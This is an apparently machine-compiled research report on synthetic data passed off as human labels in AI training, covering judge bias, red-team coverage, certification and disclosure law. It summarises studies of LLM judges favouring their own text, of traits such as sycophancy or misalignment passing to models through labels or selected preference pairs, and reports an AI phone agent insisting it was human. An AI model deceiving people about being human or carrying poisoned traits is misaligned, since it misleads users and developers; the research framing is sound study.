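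Having workers copy different chatbots doesn't restore much independence either. On the general benchmark, the errors of those three models had a correlation of 0.56, so their three labels were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families gave about two independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators aren't fully independent either, but Kohli's equivalent figures for them are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8.

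Developers often buy only one or two labels per pair of answers. The damage then comes from mistakes that recur across many pairs, because a reward model can average out noise but learns bias. As a rule of thumb, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that human preference data has more noise and less bias than synthetic preference data.

Suppose people have no overall preference between long and short answers of equal quality, but a chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, the long answer wins 62% of comparisons. The reward model will then learn to score long answers about 0.49 higher, since that gap predicts a 62% win rate. Buying more labels from the same workers would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. If the same 30% had come from people clicking at random, the reward model would have learned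 no bonus for length. So a chatbot's labels can be more accurate on average than a careless worker's and still bias the reward model more.

### Labels that start as a model's suggestion

Some workers read a chatbot's answer before choosing a label themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much this changes their labels, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. They had annotators tag excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

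On the New York excerpts, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested tags chose 81% to 87% of them, while unaided annotators chose only 40% of the same tags. The tag for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from 4 excerpts to 19, which could change an analyst's conclusion about what motivated the community. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, and those who saw them failed checks of basic understanding about as often as those who did not, so a buyer relying on speed or attention checks would not have noticed the difference.

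The researchers then used the human labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. For one tag, the score was 0.56 higher against the assisted labels.

Copied labels would similarly inflate a developer's own test of whether a model can replace human labelers. If a chatbot really agrees with people on 70% of pairs, but 30% of the "human" labels are copies of its own, measured agreement will be 79%.

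This is indirect evidence about laundering because the researchers supplied the suggestions and knew who had seen them. In one version of the task, the researchers told annotators that the suggestions came from AI. In the others, they presented them only as suggested tags or highlighted them in advance. A worker who secretly asks a chatbot to save time may check its answer less carefully than these annotators did, but subject experts may resist a bad suggestion better than crowd workers.

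### Models' preference for text like their own

Copied preference labels may also favour answers that resemble the copied model's own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models did this, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. Each comparison is between rankings of the same answer, so a difference in quality cannot explain the gap.

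*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favoured their own answers when grading against rubrics, and that the bias was stronger when a model recognised the answer as its own.

Other researchers think that much of what looks like self-preference arises because a model that answers a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checking whether the judge still favoured it. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results it repeated lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models chose items instead of writing text, and found that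 self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about which model had made each choice.

Neither result does much to rule out bias in preference labels. Chae's finding suggests that the effect depends on the text, and preference labels usually compare texts. Roytburg's control reduces the estimates without eliminating them, and Ansari's method already compares how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari's team cannot tell whether a model favours a familiar style or repeats its own medical beliefs, but either could bias a copied label.

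Suppose a developer has workers compare its model's answers with a competitor's, and people like both equally. Some workers submit the choices of the developer's own public chatbot as their own, and the chatbot picks the developer's answer 60% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, the developer's model wins 53% of comparisons. With 2,000 labels, that lead would look statistically significant.

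When one model wrote both answers, an LLM judge's preference for its own text mostly cancels out. A related bias may remain. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that LLM judges overrate text with wording that is predictable to them. Labels copied from such a judge could then push the main model towards its more typical answers and reduce their variety.

Laundered demonstrations can also distort a developer's tests. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on answers written by different LLMs, then had the same LLMs judge the results. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, each judge gave the model trained on its own answers a win rate averaging 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' ratings. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect almost disappeared. When GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels, the figure was 5.2%. If workers launder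 demonstrations with the same LLM that the developer uses as a judge, the model may therefore score well without being better.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats more often than it did before training. The effect has mostly appeared when researchers made the teacher and student from the same base model.

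Labels can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task passed on part of a teacher's liking for an animal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used labels that carry even less information. An ordinary student model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge model instructed to love an animal only chose between them. Training the student on those choices increased its preference for that animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it.

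Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of transfer when the student learned only from a judge's scores of the student's output. They found it in 17 of the 46 combinations of model, animal and task that they could test. The shifts were typically small, changing the relative odds of naming one animal over another by around 7%, and they detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also tested judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those traits appeared in the students' answers.

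There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Nief and colleagues found that the original effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. They could not examine OpenAI's training service, where Cloud's team had found the effect reliably. In their main experiment, Magistrali's team read the judge's internal probabilities, whereas a worker sees only a chatbot's written answer. The team did only preliminary work on judges that answer in text.

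A developer is most exposed to hidden traits when workers label data for its next model by copying from its own public chatbot, since the two models may share a base. Filtering the text would not help, because it contains nothing suspicious. But the chatbot would need to have a trait the developer did not want in the new model, and that trait would have to survive training on plenty of other data. For ordinary laundering, a simple bias towards long or flattering answers is probably a bigger worry, since it can spread to any model, whatever its base.

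An accurate record of who wrote each label would not prevent deliberate sabotage that works by choosing which labels to include. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected existing preference pairs to make a model more sycophantic or misaligned. The traits also passed to four models unrelated to the one used for selection.

### What copied attacks miss

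Developers can check red-team data more directly than preference labels, by testing whether each attack works. A prompt that makes the model misbehave exposes a weakness whether a person or a model wrote it. It is harder to tell which weaknesses the dataset misses, and developers pay human red-teamers in large part to find them.

Suppose attacks fall into 100 equally common kinds. A model fails on 2% of attacks of the 20 most familiar kinds and on 20% of the rest, so its true failure rate is 16.4%. If people write 1,000 test prompts spread evenly over all the kinds, the developer should measure about that rate. If workers instead have a chatbot write 600 of the prompts, and it produces only the familiar kinds, the measured rate falls to 7.8%, and the developer will think the model fails less than half as often as it does.

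Repetition also makes a test with no failures look stronger than it is. If a model resists 1,000 independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%. If 800 of the prompts are variations on 20 ideas, the test is closer to one with 220 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to about 1.4%.

Training on such a dataset creates a similar problem, because it gives the model many examples of attacks it could already resist and few of unusual ones. If the developer then tests the model on prompts from the same vendor, the score will improve even though the test has the same gaps as the training data.

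The assumption that a chatbot covers fewer kinds of attack is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from other tasks. Kohli cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that LLMs give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, even across model families. In the crowd-work trial by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, summaries that probably came from a chatbot were also much more alike than the others. Public chatbots may also refuse to write certain attacks, which would then be missing from the work of anyone who relies on them.

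Models are still useful for red-teaming because they can write far more attacks than people can, and a developer can direct them towards known weaknesses. A fair comparison between human and model-written attacks would therefore use the same number of each and report both how many succeeded and how many distinct kinds of failure they found. A batch with a 30% success rate that exposes only one weakness may be less useful than a batch with a 10% success rate that exposes forty different weaknesses.

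Red-team datasets often include people's ratings of how harmful a prompt or reply is. Copying these ratings causes the same problem as copying preference labels, because a mistaken view of harm can recur throughout the dataset.

### AI feedback and unstable human labels

A defender of synthetic labels can point out that developers already use them openly and with good results. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known early example, asks a model which of two answers better fits a written principle, then trains a reward model on its choices. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the original version combined a model's labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. The textbook puts the cost of an AI label at under a cent, compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human one, and recommends that beginners try AI feedback first.

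Models trained on AI preference labels can perform almost as well as models trained on human labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), models trained on human labels had a win rate of 60.2% on a summarising task, and models trained on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 59.2%. On a dataset of general conversations, the rates were further apart, at 55.7% and 49.2%. The best results came from using AI labels for most items and targeted human labels for 6% to 7%.

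Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined people and models on a much larger scale. They assembled 40 million preference pairs and used 26 million of them to train reward models that outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Their human annotators could consult LLMs but could not rely on them completely, and had to make the final decision. The paper still calls this human annotation, although many vendors' rules would forbid annotators from consulting LLMs.

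The human labels that laundering replaces also have serious faults. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without holding any settled opinion. In one dataset, which used a 100-point scale, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points within more than half of the similar pairs they rated. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

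This reply refutes the assumption that human labels are reliable and synthetic ones are not. But hidden substitution can still do harm, because several of the methods that make AI feedback work depend on knowing which labels came from a model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes research on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones to recover what people prefer. The developer uses the human labels to estimate the AI's bias and correct for it. If some of the "human" labels are copies of the AI's, the bias looks smaller than it is and the correction is too weak.

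Targeted labelling, in which people label only the hardest examples, is particularly vulnerable to laundering. Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs and the developer sends the hardest 600 to people. The model is wrong on 300 of those 600, and honest experts would correct every mistake. If workers copy the same model's labels for 30% of the 600, about 90 mistakes survive. The 180 laundered labels are 1.8% of the dataset, but they remove about 30% of the benefit of hiring people.

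Cleaning up unstable human labels can also make laundering worse. A buyer might repeat some questions and drop workers who contradict themselves, as Ghafouri's team suggests doing on a small scale. A person with mixed feelings may fail that test, while someone copying a chatbot will probably pass, since models tend to repeat their answers. The dataset would then be more consistent but contain fewer human opinions. The peer prediction method of Zhang, Pang and colleagues is a safer way to screen workers.

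### An experiment with known contamination

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that secretly replaces a known share of human preference labels and follows the effects through to the finished model. The closest is a mixing test by Li, Sun and colleagues, which replaced between 10% and 70% of a training set with one LLM's answers. The bias of a judge related to that LLM grew with the synthetic share, and there was no clear safe level. But the test used demonstrations rather than preference labels, and it measured the judges' favouritism, not people's opinions of the finished models.

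A better experiment would start with labels from people working under supervision. The researchers would make copies of the dataset in which a chatbot supplied 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They would spread the replacements at random in some copies and concentrate them on the hardest pairs in others, where tired workers may be most tempted to use a chatbot. They would also compare labels from one chatbot with labels from several, and test whether it matters if the chatbot shares a base model with the model being trained.

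In another set of copies, the researchers should replace the same shares of labels with random ones. They would train a reward model and a main model on each copy, repeating each run several times because results vary by chance. If a chatbot's labels do less harm overall than random ones but create a stronger preference for long or flattering answers, the experiment will have distinguished the chatbot's bias from the effect of random errors.

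Supervised people should judge the finished models, since an LLM judge might favour models trained on its own labels. The researchers should report how well each reward model predicts both majority and minority opinions, and any change in the variety of answers. They would need about 8,400 fresh human labels to detect a drop from 70% to 68% in a reward model's agreement with people. These labels would cost $84,000 at $10 each and could be used to test every reward model.

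For red-team data, the researchers would replace human attacks with model-written ones in the same proportions, train a model on each mixture and record the failure rate measured with each dataset. They would then test every model on new attacks written under supervision by people who had seen none of the training prompts. The difference between the two failure rates would measure how much laundering overstates robustness.

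An experiment could measure the harm done by secrecy itself by giving two teams the same contaminated data and budget, but telling only one which labels came from a model. That team could give those labels less weight, correct their bias or recheck the hardest cases. If its model were no better than the other team's, the developer's main loss from laundering would be the money it paid for human work.

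## Whether certification and disclosure law change the incentives

A vendor could attach a certificate to human-made items so that the developer can identify them. Dishonest vendors would want to attach it to synthetic items too, because it raises the price, so the certificate is informative only if faking it costs more than it earns.

### When a certificate tells the buyer something

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, express this as a formula. They borrow from Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signals, in which a qualification tells employers something only if weaker candidates find it too costly to get. Let π be the premium that buyers pay for goods with a human-made label, c_H an honest seller's cost of documenting human work, and c_A a dishonest seller's cost of falsely claiming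 it, including damage to reputation and legal liability. The label is informative when

c_A > π > c_H

In the rubric example, a human rubric is worth $20 and a synthetic one $4, so faking must cost more than the $16 premium. The condition's limit on the cost of honest documentation is too high for data, because it leaves out the cost of producing the data. A human rubric costs $11.50 more to make than a synthetic one, so honest documentation can cost at most $4.50. Above that, the seller would earn more by openly selling synthetic rubrics.

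Suppose documentation costs $1 and faking costs $14. A vendor that can find lawyers to write its rubrics earns $7 by using them, $5.50 by faking and $3.50 by selling openly synthetic rubrics, so it stays honest. A vendor that can't find lawyers will fake. Faking would have to cost more than $16 to deter both vendors.

The vendor pays most of that cost only if a false claim is discovered. If one false claim in ten is discovered, each discovery has to cost the vendor more than $160, including the lost premium.

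McGurk and Khachaturov expect the condition to become harder to meet, because the spread of synthetic goods raises the premium for human-made ones while better imitation makes faking cheaper. They also argue that logic partly guarantees the condition, since a human-made label on an AI-made good is false by definition. This does little to protect buyers, because a launderer only needs them to believe the label.

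A seller can promise human-made work with almost no effort, so the promise alone is not reliable evidence. 404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* describes Research Gold, a website that sells systematic reviews and draft manuscripts to medical researchers. The eight experts on its team page do not exist. Another page listed real researchers, one of whom said she had no relationship with the company and had never agreed to appear there. When the reporter called, an AI agent insisted that it was a real person. Another apparent AI agent emailed a quote of $1,900 for a review of how blogs affect children under five.

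The reporter did not buy the review, so the article doesn't directly establish how the company writes its reviews. But the claims about its staff were false, and the only consequence the article mentions is that the company took down the page naming the real researchers.

The reporter exposed the borrowed identities by contacting one of the people listed. A developer can rarely do that, because vendors keep clients and workers apart. An independent certifier could hold the workers' names, contact a random sample of them, and report the result without telling either side who the other is.

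### What existing schemes certify

The best-known provenance schemes were not built for rubrics and preference labels, and most of them answer a different question.

The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, publishes standards for describing a dataset, including its source and how it was made. The supplier writes the description, so a dishonest one can lie, although a buyer can sue more easily over a false written statement than over silence.

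Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed history to a file. McGurk and Khachaturov note that this history can include edits and AI use but does not establish what a person contributed. For example, the web page where a lawyer completes a task could sign a record that the lawyer typed an answer over 40 minutes. That record would be genuine even if the lawyer was copying the answer from a chatbot on a phone.

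Fairly Trained, Ed Newton-Rex's non-profit, certifies that AI companies have permission to use their training data. Having permission does not mean the data is human-made, because a developer can also have permission to use a synthetic dataset.

The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark concerns human origin, but it is for books. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spelling checks. The Guild controls the mark and can act against misuse, but only after someone discovers it.

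| Scheme | What it covers | Who vouches for it | What a cheat risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | Source and production method of a dataset | The supplier | Whatever its contract says |
| C2PA content credentials | A file's recorded history | The software or device that signs it | Loss of the right to sign |
| Fairly Trained | Permission to use training data | The non-profit, from the company's submission | Loss of certification |
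| Human Authored | Human authorship of a book | The author | Loss of the mark and possible legal action |

Certification schemes and disclosure laws mostly rely on someone's own claim that the data is human-made, adding a record of that claim or a penalty if it is false. That can raise the cost of faking, but probably not above the premium for human-made data unless someone also checks the claim.

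A scheme for data work would first have to define what it certifies. McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether human judgement, attention or responsibility is an essential part of what the buyer is paying for. This is close to the earlier test of whether a model supplied the part the developer was buying. They also propose that the record show who wrote the item, who reviewed it, who is accountable for it and which stages were synthetic. A rubric's certificate might then show that a lawyer chose the criteria, a model drafted the wording and a second lawyer checked it.

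Honest workers might still hesitate to admit using a model. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions in which Mandel and Imas found that even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay for art. If developers reacted the same way, a worker who admitted using a model to check grammar could lose most of the premium for human-made data. The effect may be weaker because developers care more about a model's performance than about authenticity. A contract could remove workers' doubt about their pay by setting the same price whether or not they used permitted help.

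McGurk and Khachaturov also want workers to be able to take their records from one platform to another. This would help with the insecurity that weakens honesty on short projects. A worker whose project ended without warning could still show certified work to the next vendor, and so would have more to lose by cheating. But a false accusation could also follow them, so portable records would need a good appeals process.

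Cost limits how thorough any scheme can be. The $4.50 available for documentation is a little over a third of the $12 it costs to make the rubric. At the same ratio, a $1 preference label would leave less than 40 cents for documentation, which would have to be almost entirely automatic. Fixed fees also favour large vendors, because a $20,000 annual audit would use up the whole $4.50 per rubric for any vendor that sold fewer than about 4,450 rubrics a year.

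McGurk and Khachaturov cite Darby and Karni's prediction that formal verification will appear when buyers cannot check large claims, the market is big enough to cover the fixed costs, and buyers can coordinate. About five companies account for most spending on human data, so they should be able to coordinate fairly easily. The main obstacle is their secrecy about suppliers.

### Two experiments on disclosure and liability

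Buyers must also be able to use the information in a certificate. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this in a simulated market for AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited through Prolific, each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins if the answer was correct. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%.

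Depending on their group, participants faced three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Some saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The score was therefore an imperfect certificate, and its usefulness depended on the number of lemons.

| Lemons among ten systems | Systems with a high score | Share of those that were good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
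|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The scores did not make people delegate more often, but they helped people choose better systems when they did delegate. Another group of 30 people faced nine lemons and also saw a second score that, together with the first, identified the good system with certainty. They answered about three more questions in every ten correctly than people who saw no scores. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions and earned roughly a fifth less than they would have by always delegating to the good system.

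Participants without scores learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. A developer that buys mixed batches gets much less feedback than these participants did.

The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. If 60% are synthetic and nobody can tell which, the price is $10.40 and honest sellers leave. Suppose every human rubric and a third of the synthetic ones receive a certificate. Two thirds of certified rubrics are then human, the certified price is $14.67, and an honest seller makes $2.67 per rubric before paying for documentation. If 90% are synthetic, the same certification rates give a certified price of only $8, and honest sellers still leave. An imperfect certificate therefore works best if it is introduced before laundering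 is widespread.

However, the quality of the AI systems in the experiment was fixed, while data sellers can choose to pass off synthetic data as human-made. In the 60% case, a seller who used a model instead of people would get the certificate a third of the time and sell the rest for $4, for an average profit of $7.06. Even at a certified price of $20, switching to a model would earn 83 cents more than supplying human-made data. The experiment's scores were also accurate by design. The experiment therefore supports accurate disclosure as a remedy for adverse selection, but doesn't test whether disclosure can control moral hazard.

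*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied markets in which sellers could cheat. In each market, four experts competed for four consumers. Each consumer had either a big or a small problem, and only the expert knew which. The expert could provide an expensive treatment that cured both problems or a cheap one that cured only the small problem. Consumers could stay out of the market. About 300 people played each role under three sets of rules.

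With no special rules, 66% of consumers went to an expert, and the groups earned 61% of the maximum possible. Neither figure changed significantly when consumers could verify which treatment they had received and experts could charge only for that treatment. Under liability, which forced experts to cure the problem, 78% of consumers took part and earnings rose to 84% of the maximum. Consumers and experts both gained, although under each set of rules roughly 30% of experts planned to cheat at least one consumer.

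Liability mattered even more when Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the experts. With no special rules, only 44% to 50% of human consumers went to an expert, depending on what data the model had been given, and earnings were 37% to 38% of the maximum. With liability, both figures matched those for human experts. When the model also played the consumers, they always went to an expert if liability applied and never did otherwise.

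Developers should keep provenance records even if vendors are liable for bad data. In the game, the liability rule still allowed experts to provide the cheap treatment for a small problem and charge for the expensive one. That is the closest thing in the game to laundering, where the data may work well but the developer pays for human labour that nobody did. A promise that data will improve a model would not prevent this, so the liability has to cover origin as well.

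The poor result for verification may also not carry over to data. In the experiment, verification stopped experts from charging for a treatment they had not provided, but still let them provide one that did not work. A developer can test whether data work but lacks evidence of who produced them. The experiment's software also enforced liability perfectly, whereas a real vendor would be held liable only if the developer could prove what had happened.

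### What the law requires, and of whom

The main disclosure laws apply to developers, who are the ones a laundering vendor deceives.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form, which covers every stage of training, including alignment. Providers must say whether they used synthetic data made by them or on their behalf, including AI feedback, and name any model on the market that produced it. Another section is for a narrative description of other sources, such as datasets that people labelled on commission.

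Suppose a vendor sells a developer 10,000 preference labels as human-made, but 2,000 of them came from a chatbot. The developer will describe all 10,000 as human. Even if it knew about the 2,000, it would not have to publish the number, because the disclosure form does not require the exact mix of sources. The form's synthetic data section also excludes AI used to clean or enrich data, for example by writing image descriptions, which a vendor could be selling as human work.

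Developers must complete the summary accurately and in good faith. This gives them a reason to ask vendors where their data came from, but perhaps also a reason not to ask too much, because a developer that has never checked a vendor's claim can repeat it in good faith.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).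 It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it is unlikely to investigate whether a lawyer really wrote a rubric, because the Commission's notice rules out a work-by-work assessment.

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement had not yet begun, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so that count is a weak guide to compliance now.

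Another EU rule could make laundering itself harder. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video must now add machine-readable marks to the output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. In August, OpenAI was using content credentials and watermarks that it had extended to audio but not yet to text. Marks on text would help developers catch some answers pasted from AI systems, but not preference labels copied from them.

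California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also applies to developers. The current wording, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires them to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, the types of labels, and whether development used synthetic data generation. The original act, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, counts testing and validation as training, so the duty covers test data too.

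On synthetic data, the act requires developers to disclose only whether they used any. Most large developers can truthfully say yes because they openly generate it themselves, and their answer would be the same if vendors were also selling them large amounts of synthetic data as human-made. The act also defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics, a definition that fits poorly when a worker asks a chatbot to choose between two answers.

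AB 2013 does not mention enforcement or financial penalties, as Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* points out, although the state might be able to enforce the act under its general unfair competition law. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the act as unconstitutional. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule the act constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July the advocacy group CAIDP, which follows the case on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected a decision later in the year.

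The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which could include a vendor's false claim that its data is human-made. But the data cases that *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) discusses involve companies that used people's data without proper consent. In some, the FTC made the company delete models trained on the data. That remedy would be a poor fit when a vendor passes off synthetic data as human-made, because the developer would lose its model over the vendor's lie. Developers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they would have to sue for fraud or breach of contract.

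| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires about origin |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | The model developer | A general description of human-labelled data, and the names of models that made synthetic data |
| EU marking of AI output | The company whose AI system generates the output | A machine-readable mark |
| California's AB 2013 | The developer | Whether it bought data and whether it used synthetic data generation |
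| US deception law | Vendors and developers | No misleading claims |
| Contract warranty | The vendor that signs it | Whatever the contract says |

A contract is therefore the most direct way to bind a vendor, but standard wording may not cover synthetic data sold as human-made. Mayer Brown's *Synthetic Data as a Deal Asset* (2026) lists promises that a company buying an AI business should demand about its synthetic data, covering legal rights, compliance with the generating model's terms, quality control, secrecy and legal claims. None is a promise that the other data came from people. A business that believes its data are human-made, or pretends to, would have nothing to declare under these clauses. The law firm also recommends a full inventory that separates synthetic data from other kinds, which would at least force the seller to state whether each dataset is synthetic.

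Mayer Brown's advice also identifies legal harms that hidden synthetic data can cause even when the data is of good quality. Many AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model. If a worker pastes in answers from a rival's chatbot, the developer may train on text it had no right to use that way. US copyright law also requires a human author, so a developer that pays for exclusive ownership of a simulated company's emails and reports may have no copyright in them if a model wrote them. A vendor's promises about legal rights could therefore give the developer a claim without proving that the data made its model worse.

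Cofone and colleagues doubt that the law should rely so heavily on whether data is real or synthetic. They want regulators to consider the risks of using the data and the assumptions behind it. Under that approach, a strict rule on origin would add cost with little benefit for code that passes good tests. The rule would be easier to justify for preference labels, because a synthetic label is only a model's prediction of what people prefer.

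### A record that would show whether certification works

A certifier that reports no cheating may have honest vendors or poor checks. To tell which, it should have independent testers submit items of known origin without the staff's knowledge, and publish how many synthetic items the staff certified and how many human items they rejected. If the certifier catches 80% of the planted fakes and finds no others in a random sample of 300 certified items, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.3% of certified items are synthetic. The testers would have to disguise their fakes as well as they can, since a dishonest vendor will use the best disguise available.

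The same tests would measure what faking costs. Suppose each attempt costs the testers $2 and succeeds 30% of the time. With a premium of $16, a launderer would gain $2.80 per attempt on average, so the certifier would need to take more than $4 from the launderer for each failed attempt to make cheating unprofitable. The certifier should also publish what honest vendors spend on documentation and how much more developers pay for certified data. If developers pay no more, honest vendors have little reason to join.

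The certifier, rather than the vendor, has to choose which orders to check. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that public report cards on healthcare led to risk selection, in which providers improve their scores by avoiding difficult patients. If vendors chose, they could similarly submit only the orders they were sure would pass. The record should therefore list every order that a vendor sold as certified, which ones the certifier drew at random, and what happened after each failed check, including refunds, withdrawn data, revoked certificates and successful appeals.

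None of this would show that certification had reduced laundering, because honest vendors may be the first to sign up. A fairer test would admit half of the vendors that apply, chosen by lottery, and place the same disguised orders with both groups a year later. If certification cut the share of workers who launder from 15% to 5%, the trial would need about 140 workers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, assuming the check for laundering made no errors. It would need more if the check did make errors, or if workers at the same vendor tended to behave alike.
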